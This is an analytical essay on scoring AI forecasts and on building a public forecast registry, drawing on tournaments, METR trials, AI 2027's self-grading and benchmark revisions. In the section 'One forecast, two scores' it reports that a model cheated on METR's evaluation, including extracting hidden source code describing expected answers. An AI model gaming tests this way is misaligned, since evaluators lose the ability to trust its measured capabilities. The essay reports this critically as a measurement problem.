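Some participants had already raised their forecasts during the tournament. At first, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They raised that estimate after Minerva, and Steinhardt quotes a participant who took his first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress. Even so, the superforecasters' final forecasts gave only a 9.3% probability to the MATH score that AI reached, compared with 21.4% from the experts.

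Experts and superforecasters were too cautious about AI, but they expected too much of climate technology, where the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may expect more of their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Across the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

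The tournament's organisers had also hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose views on extinction to trust. So far they cannot, because accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk people saw.

### Asking the same experts again

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. Researchers can ask the same people a question twice and compare their answers, rather than rely on their memory of what they used to think.

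Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

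That comparison rests on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a commenter on the post pointed out. With so few problems, the model's true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what some model could already do. The 14% forecast for 2026 was still too low, since the forecast was for the best score and GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, but the size of the error is uncertain.

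In spring 2026 the panel again answered a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The superforecasters, who had expected less change, raised their average more, but we can't tell whether the missed coding forecast influenced them.

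Some of the experts' newer forecasts already look cautious. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also measures an 80% time horizon, which requires a model to succeed four times in five. The record was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours. The forecast could still prove right, but most of the predicted rise had happened within three weeks.

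Forecasts can be misreported even when the questions are well written. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's first report contained an error about a question that asked people to predict how panelists would later judge AI. The institute corrected the report after an outside blogger criticized it in detail.

### Developers who thought they were faster

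*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI* reports a randomised trial for which METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from major open-source projects in early 2025. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

| | Effect of AI on time taken |
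|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 24% less |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less |
| What METR measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 40%, according to Domenic, one of the developers who took part.

The developers based their second estimate on their experience of doing the work and had not seen the results, so hindsight bias doesn't explain their error. If METR had only interviewed them at the end, it would have heard a sincere account that was wrong even about the direction of the effect. Recording their forecasts would not have exposed the error either, because their later estimates closely matched those forecasts; only the timed comparison revealed it. Checking a forecast like this one requires measuring the outcome as well as recording the prediction.

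The measured slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) later estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who returned for a second study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably did speed up open-source developers by late 2025, but it doesn't trust these numbers much. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that some developers depended on AI so heavily that they would not work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task harder to interpret. Developers also withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, which probably made the estimated speed-up too small.

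The second study again included predictions that developers made before the random assignment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them a lot of time, compared with 6% overall. So developers may have some sense of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

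### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a story about how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, so most of its events have no probabilities attached. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. Lifland accepts that adding detail made the story less likely to come true, but thinks specific hypotheses are useful anyway.

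Brier scores require probabilities, which the predictions for 2025 lacked. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded them in February 2026, they instead estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means that a quantity is growing as fast as they depicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when they published, and they had it reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. It took six months, until October, so by this rough calculation the pace was a third. OpenAI's revenue exceeded their prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

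The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) combined such figures into an overall pace of about 65%, which the group raised to about 75% in July. The original 65% is an average by category. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and the graders did not want that topic to dominate the result. They disclosed the results of both methods and chose the less flattering one.

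They used the pace to adjust the rest of the scenario's timeline. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, this becomes about 32 to 51 months, so the same events run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75% of the forecast pace, without that allowance, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

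This looks a lot like the defence that "only the timing was off", which Tetlock's experts relied on to preserve their views. But Lifland and Kokotajlo quantified the delay and changed their forecasts. During 2025 they pushed back their expected dates for AI becoming able to automate coding, to 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the project's dates slightly earlier. Other forecasters followed a similar pattern. Of those tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

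The pace measure can therefore reveal an error about the speed of progress but not about where it is heading, because even very slow growth only delays the same ending. Someone who believes that AI will keep getting better at coding tests but will not be able to run a research project for decades would also have expected scores to rise in 2025, so a pace of 65% on those scores doesn't count against her view. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. To test the ending as well, AI 2027 would need to name either a pace so slow that its authors would abandon the story instead of postponing it, or an event that their critics think will not happen.

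An item's pace can also depend on which prediction the graders use. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind AI 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the authors originally shared, which contained a mistake. They report both numbers, and readers who had relied on the graph could reasonably use the lower one.

A wrong starting point can also distort the result. The graders gave a score of only 17% to uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up a company's AI research. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the initial uplift. The AI Futures Project told another reader that it had made the original estimate, which was too high, before METR's trial appeared. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the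 year, so the score makes a misjudged baseline look like slow progress.

Grading the qualitative predictions took more judgment. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found little sign that this was common but considered the prediction right in spirit, because people were giving agents more independence. The forecasters were stricter with themselves elsewhere. They conceded that the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the predicted three to nine, and that some claims had already been true when published. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned", or shares its developers' aims, until something goes badly wrong.

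### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI had set September 2026 as its target for building an "automated research intern". On September 6, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It defines the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Unlike most public predictions about AI, the target had a date, and OpenAI reported on time. But "under human direction" could cover anything from setting the task to intervening every hour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That may fit OpenAI's definition, since human interns need help too. A sceptic could reasonably say that a system that needs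 help with a day's work has not shown that it can handle several days' work. OpenAI did not specify in the original goal how much help was allowed, so this disagreement cannot be settled.

A company's goal is also a weaker test of foresight than an outsider's forecast, because the company can direct people and computing power towards meeting it, or choose a modest target. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI still has time to agree with an outside tester on what such a system must do unaided and who will judge whether it does.

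### Which forecasts get recorded and scored

All these results come from people who were willing to record their forecasts. Epoch AI reports that most of the 421 people in its 2025 survey came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They were close on several benchmarks but expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Since even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue, the general public might have been further off, but we can't know that from this survey.

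Selection can also make experts look more accurate. Steinhardt thought AI researchers were worse at forecasting than general forecasters until he saw the tournament's experts do better than its superforecasters on benchmarks. He suspects that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right than those who don't. He also thinks people try harder when they have to give a number than when they talk casually.

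Many recorded forecasts never receive a score. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). In the 2025 survey, a question about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's persuasive abilities lapsed because OpenAI stopped rating those abilities.

The forecasts that resolve first can be misleading about a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives 2030 as the median date for each of 100 milestones, and half of them do arrive before 2030 and half after. By 2026, perhaps 20 have arrived, all earlier than the date she gave. Scoring only those 20 would suggest that she always underestimates AI progress, even though her forecasts were accurate. The olympiad question has this problem because it resolved when AI won gold. But the tournament's benchmark questions had fixed resolution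 dates, and forecasters' predictions were too low on those as well.

One remedy is to include the milestones that did not arrive. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* does this for a 2016 expert survey. It dates AI's ability to group unfamiliar objects into classes to 2021, almost exactly when the experts had expected it. It also lists milestones it judges unmet, such as phone banking, which the experts had expected AI to handle as well as a human by 2022. It describes the exercise as hard and subjective, because someone had to decide years later what each short description meant.

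People can also grade statements that weren't recorded as forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public remarks and compares them with events. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The post rates this mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Aidan McLau's prediction is easier to score. He gave a 60% chance to one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems with a different model about eight months after his deadline. However, such a collection includes only remarks that its compiler remembers or can find, and bold remarks are easier to find.

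Critics sometimes have to make a forecast precise enough to score. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines what would fulfill that prediction and puts the chance at about 6%. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction but says a more precise one, with some earlier milestones, would have been better. If the deadline passes without such a system, Anthropic could still reply that its prediction didn't use Redwood's definition.

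## Which features of registration carry over to AI forecasts

Anthropic had not supplied a definition for its prediction, so Redwood had to write one. A registry could have required it at the start, along with many other details that researchers provide when they register a study. Some of those requirements suit forecasts as they are, and others need changing.

| Feature | What it does for a study | Does it carry over to AI forecasts? |
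|---|---|---|
| Outside timestamp | Proves that the plan came before the results | Yes, unchanged |
| Complete list | Reveals the failures | Yes, and forecasts need it more because they cost so little to make |
| Fixed measure | Stops researchers from picking the best-looking outcome | Partly, because other people control the measure |
| Independent judge | Compares the report with the plan | Yes, if the resolution rule leaves little to decide |
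| Log of amendments | Separates planned choices from later ones | Yes for the wording of the question; probabilities should be free to change |
| Penalty for non-compliance | Gives researchers a reason to register and report | Yes for bad record-keeping, but not for being wrong |
| Control of error rates | Limits false positives across many tests | Not in its usual form |

### Timestamps and complete lists

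An outside timestamp is the easiest feature to copy, and a recent study of electricity prices shows why it matters. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model that reads market notices could help predict price spikes in Australia. Before opening their test data, they froze their plan and computed a hash of it, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They recorded the time of the final freeze as 1:53:11 a.m. on October 18, 2026. But the plan stayed on their own machines, and they acknowledge that the hashes show "that files are unchanged, not when they were frozen". Someone who wrote a plan after seeing the results could compute a valid hash and claim an earlier date.

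They could have fixed this by posting the hash on a public site that dates its entries, while keeping the plan private. Even then, all the price jumps in the test period had happened, and the prices were public, before the first version of the plan existed, so readers would have to trust the team's records that nobody had looked at the prices. A forecast of a future event avoids this problem unless the forecaster has inside knowledge. An employee of an AI developer who gives a benchmark result a 95% chance may already have seen the result, so an entry should state what unpublished information its author has.

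A trial takes years, but a forecaster can file 50 predictions in an afternoon, so the list of forecasts has to be complete, including entries that lapsed. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 50 events, and 30 of them happen. Her average Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. If she can dismiss ten of her 20 misses as badly worded questions, her score improves to 0.19. A registry should keep lapsed entries visible, with the reason for each, and someone other than the forecaster should decide which entries lapse.

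### When the measure changes

Researchers running a trial choose its outcome and usually measure it themselves. They may switch to another outcome, but nobody outside the trial will redefine an outcome such as death within 30 days while the trial is running. An AI forecaster usually depends on a benchmark owned by someone else, who may correct it, replace it or change how models are tested on it.

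Epoch AI has corrected FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, several times. In January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it found faults affecting two problems in the hardest tier and adjusted the scores it had already published. In May, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. The corrected set, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In the hardest tier, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43 of the original 50.

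These corrections can reverse the result of a forecast. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, or 40%, and none of the seven that Epoch removed. Its score on the remaining 43 would be 46.5%, before any regrading of the corrected problems. A forecast of "at least 45%" would have been wrong in May and right in June, although the model had not changed. Epoch keeps the old version online and lists what it changed, so a forecaster can specify which version counts. If she chooses the old one, however, she may find that nobody runs new models on it.

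A benchmark can also stop being useful while a forecast about it is still open. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. If developers stop reporting their results on that test, the highest reported score will stay the same even as models improve, and someone who predicted slow progress will be wrongly credited with being right.

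The same model can also get very different scores on the same version of a benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models must work out without instructions. A model plays them through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. It scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

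Both scores are useful. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize plans to publish both from now on. But someone who forecast in the spring that a model would score "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" is now right or wrong depending on which score the judge uses.

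Some forecasters anticipated this problem. On Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that other users write, the creator of *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* realised after trading had begun that the rules did not cover outside harnesses. In April 2026 the creator leaned towards excluding those built by third parties and asked traders for suggestions. One replied that nobody could define such a harness objectively. Nobody discussed a harness that ARC Prize runs itself using a developer's own features. Astra passed 50% on both harnesses, so the gap did not affect this question, but it would have mattered at a threshold of 70%.

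Another market, Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, relied on "the human baseline, as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark". Traders took this to mean the second-best human performance on each level. When ARC Prize updated the baseline, one trader sold a position because "the rules changed". In its September post, ARC Prize compares Astra with the median player who completed each level and concludes that Astra surpassed human parity in the number of actions needed. A judge could answer yes based on that conclusion, or no because 99.9% is less than 100%.

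More specific rules do help. An earlier Manifold market on when a method would reach 85% on another ARC test limited running costs to roughly $10,000. OpenAI's o3 model passed 85%, but a trader pointed out that it had cost far more than the limit, and the option for success before 2025 resolved as no. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), a question about an ARC contest, specified the leaderboard column that would settle it. That is easier to do for a contest with its own fixed rules than for a benchmark that stays in use for years.

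### One forecast, two scores

How evaluators treat cheating can matter as much as which harness they choose. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

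Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% chance that the estimate would be above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Above 24 hours? | Brier score of a 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
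| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |

A sceptic who had said 20% would score 0.04 under the standard method and 0.64 under the others. So how cheating is scored determines which forecaster did better, and each could reasonably prefer the method that favours her. A model that gets the answer by cheating has not shown that it can do the task, but counting every such attempt as a failure may understate what it could have done without cheating.

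If the forecast had specified METR's standard method, the answer would be a clear no. But the number behind that answer is doubtful, because the interval includes 24 hours and METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. A forecaster could instead have the entry lapse whenever the tester says its own estimate is unreliable. However, very capable models may be the hardest to measure, so this rule could remove the cases in which someone who expected fast progress would have been right. The forecast therefore needs a second way to settle the question before the entry lapses.

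### Judges, amendments and penalties

When different harnesses produce different scores, neither the forecaster nor the company whose model is involved should choose between them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. A judge who had to name the harness in each verdict would probably have caught the mistake.

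Independence is partly a matter of degree, because testers need access to models. OpenAI supports FrontierMath, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A registry can still use these results, but the entry should disclose the connection, and someone independent of both the tester and the developer should apply the resolution rule.

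A log of amendments carries over well. Lin and colleagues made 44 dated amendments to their plan, many of them after seeing results from earlier data. Two days before the final freeze, they added a hypothesis about price jumps within 24 hours because the earlier data had looked favourable. They disclose this, so readers know to be more suspicious of that hypothesis than of the original ones. In a forecasting market, the log should also record the probability just before and after each clarification of the question, because people who traded earlier were answering a slightly different question.

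Lin and colleagues also fixed the wording of some of their conclusions in advance. If a certain calculation gave a particular result, they had to state in the article that the improvement could not be attributed to the content of the notices. It did, so they printed the statement and added that they had since come to doubt the calculation. A forecaster could similarly commit to starting any later discussion of an event with her original probability and its score.

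Penalties are harder to transfer. Medical journals can refuse to publish unregistered trials, though they often don't, but nobody needs permission to publish a forecast. A registry could penalise forecasters who conceal an entry or withhold information the judge needs, for example by giving that entry the worst possible score. It should not add a penalty for being wrong, because the Brier score already penalises inaccurate forecasts and people who fear a further penalty may file only safe predictions. The registry has to apply the penalty itself, because a penalty that forecasters can waive would do little to deter them.

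### Many forecasts, few independent events

To limit the chance of a lucky success, Lin and colleagues divided the usual 5% false-positive rate equally between two hypotheses and would have tested a third only if the first had succeeded. A forecaster isn't testing hypotheses in this way, so she has no such rate to divide. If her list of forecasts is complete, her average score already includes every miss.

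A forecaster who registers her forecasts still needs enough of them to distinguish skill from luck. For example, if the events she gives a 70% chance actually happen 60% of the time, we would need about 180 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Forecasts about AI are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues tested more than 30,000 forecasts at each horizon, but their data included only five price jumps, on three different days, so they could neither establish nor rule out a benefit over 24 hours. Similarly, if a forecaster's 40 predictions about benchmark scores all depend on whether one company releases a strong model before December, she has effectively made one large bet. Lin and colleagues accounted for this dependence by treating whole days, or blocks of three days, as units in their statistics. A registry could likewise group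 forecasts that depend on the same release or the same tester and report the number of groups beside the average score.

### Updating forecasts and influencing developers

A registry of AI forecasts should keep the question fixed but let forecasters change their probabilities. Researchers weaken a test if they change its main outcome after seeing the data, but forecasts get worse if forecasters ignore strong new evidence.

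A registry also has to decide in advance which probability to score. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year, raises this to 60% in July and 90% in October, and the event happens on December 31. Her first forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 and her last 0.01, where lower is better. If every day of the year counts equally, her average is about 0.29. The first score measures what she could foresee in January, while the last mostly reflects news that had come out by autumn. The average gives her a reason to update promptly and still counts her early forecasts. Registries should report both the first score and the average, so that she can't quote only the better one.

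Publishing an AI forecast can also affect whether it comes true, because developers can read it and respond, whereas registering a trial does not make a drug work better. None of the evidence here measures how often developers respond to forecasts, but they clearly respond to published test results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model's weaknesses inspired OpenAI staff to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. They found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move and dropping its oldest moves. Changing two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Someone who took the original low score as a sign of slow progress might have been wrong partly because ARC Prize published its analysis.

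A conditional forecast can keep a successful warning from looking like a mistake. Someone who fears a serious cyberattack could give it a 20% chance if developers add no new protections and 5% if they do. Only one of these conditions will be met, and the forecast for the other will lapse. Publishing only a hash and revealing the forecast later would stop it from influencing anyone, but would also make it useless as a warning. It seems best to publish forecasts in full by default and use hashes only when publishing the forecast would itself be dangerous.

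### Existing proposals

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes the closest thing to a registry of AI forecasts. In its main example, a developer gives a regulator a model and the results of its own tests. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task with a wider variety of inputs, then puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they can't run the new tests. The staff read a detailed description of the tests and predict whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator compares their predictions with what the model does. If they do little better than chance, they probably don't understand how the model will behave outside the original tests, and the regulator might ask for more testing or delay the release.

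Chan's method solves several of the problems above, since the measure stays the same for the few days needed, the forecaster isn't the judge, and one exercise can produce hundreds of scored predictions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubted that evaluators could build a track record of forecasting AI capabilities, partly because there may be few generations of models before they become dangerous. Chan's method would produce more predictions per generation, but they would all concern one existing model, so they would reveal little about how well anyone can forecast the next model's capabilities.

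A developer that always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time if its model fails 90% of the tests, so Chan suggests comparing its forecasts with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. A regulator might also want to penalize missed capabilities more heavily than false alarms, but Chan warns that this could encourage developers to overestimate their models. Suppose a developer loses four points for a missed capability and one for a false alarm, and thinks its model has a 30% chance of passing a test. It expects to lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points by predicting failure and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 by predicting success, so it will predict success even though it thinks failure is more likely. The regulator could avoid this by asking for a probability, giving it an ordinary Brier score, and applying its extra caution to the release decision instead.

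Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worthwhile, because a developer could run the additional tests without predicting anything. Everyone may also be about equally bad at predicting the results. Chan suggests that developers start with internal trials, where they have less reason to cheat.

Registered predictions about AI experiments can be informative when they fail. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) studied groups of 32 AI agents that exchanged messages about whether a claim was true. Fukushima predicted from measurements of single agents that groups could not settle on the wrong answer if each agent read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average. In 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, even when 24 of the 32 agents began with the right answer. Fukushima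 reports the failure in the article's summary and attributes it mainly to the wording of the claims, which favoured the correct side less than the calculation had assumed.

The resolution rule was also faulty. Fukushima had counted the prediction as confirmed if, past the critical point, fewer than 20% of groups that started mostly wrong ended up wrong after eight rounds. But in a simulation based on Fukushima's own assumptions, 67% still ended up wrong just past that point because eight rounds were too few, so the test would have failed there even if the theory had been right. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by checking, before they file a forecast, how their rule would resolve if their view were correct.

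Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, wants researchers to register studies that use AI agents as participants. She ran 2,430 versions of a simulated experiment on anchoring, the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has just seen, varying the model, prompt and other settings. Some versions produced strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. In her template, researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, and how many prompts they had already tried. They can also plan changes in advance, such as using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

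Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little point in registering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. She replies that low cost makes it easy to keep trying versions until one works. That is a good reason to want a record, but low cost also makes the record easier to fake, since a researcher can run everything first and then sign the template's statement that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie. Some of her evidence for preregistration comes from Registered Reports, which include advance review and a promise of publication that a template alone doesn't provide. Forecasters of future events have less opportunity to run the test first, and they could borrow her practice of recording exact versions and planned changes to deal with harnesses and benchmark revisions.

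In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher considers a registry linked to a journal that would publish results whether or not an experiment worked, so that researchers could avoid repeating failures. Scher concludes that the full registry is probably not a good idea. A failed experiment reveals little unless competent researchers ran it, good reviewers may have better things to do, and some safety work is private or dangerous to publish. Scher prefers cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

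The first two objections are weaker for forecasts, because a judge can record a miss in one line and readers can judge competence from a long list of scores without a reviewer. Secrecy and danger remain problems. A forecast that models will soon help people make a particular weapon could draw attention to that weapon, and withdrawing the forecast might draw even more. A trusted third party could hold such entries privately, provided that the public list includes the number of private entries.

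### A model entry

In an earlier example, a forecaster predicted that a model would reach a 50% time horizon of 100 hours by the end of 2027, but did not say what would happen to the forecast if the tester stopped publishing figures. The illustrative entry below covers that case. Its probabilities are invented.

The forecaster has checked the rule against METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because METR did not consider those estimates robust, a similar result in late 2027 would mean using the fallback to settle the question. She therefore expects to need the fallback. Since it may also fail, she files a linked forecast of the chance that nobody will be able to settle the question.

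| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filed | December 1, 2026, on a public registry that dates entries and does not allow edits |
| Question | Will METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours for any AI model by December 31, 2027? |
| Forecast | 55%, if the question can be settled |
| Measure | METR's central estimate by its standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, using its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks or any set that METR names as their replacement |
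| Cut-off | The judge reads METR's site as it stands on January 31, 2028, ignoring models that METR first reported on after December 31, 2027. Later corrections go in the log but do not change the result |
| Yes | At least one estimate reaches 100 hours, and METR does not call that estimate unreliable |
| When the fallback applies | The answer is not yes, and METR either reported no estimates between July 1 and December 31, 2027, or said that it could not reliably measure a model it reported on in those months |
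| No | The answer is not yes, and the fallback does not apply |
| Fallback | By March 31, 2028, three judges look for tests published by the end of 2027 that used at least 20 software tasks, each taking a skilled person 100 hours or more. The answer is yes if any model completed at least half the tasks in one such test without cheating, and no if such tests exist but no model did. If there are no such tests, the entry is void |
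| Judges | The registry's question editor, who may not forecast on this question or work for METR or an AI developer. For the fallback, the forecaster names a second judge, and someone who gave the event less than 30% names a third |
| Linked forecast | 35% that this entry will be void |
| Reasons | METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, though METR did not consider it robust. To reach 100 hours by the deadline, the horizon would have to double about every six months |
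| What would change her mind | If METR has reported no reliable estimate above 40 hours by June 30, 2027, she expects to lower her forecast to about 25% |
| Updates and scoring | She may add new dated probabilities until the deadline, and the old ones stay visible. The registry reports the Brier score of her first forecast and the daily average |
| Conditions | None. The forecast stands even if developers pause training or governments restrict it |
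| Inside knowledge and interests | She has no access to unreleased models or unpublished results, and no bets or shares that depend on the answer |
| Her other forecasts | The registry lists all 14 of her open entries, three of which also depend on METR's estimates |
| Report afterwards | Whatever the result, she will give her first probability and its score before any explanation |
| Amendments | None |
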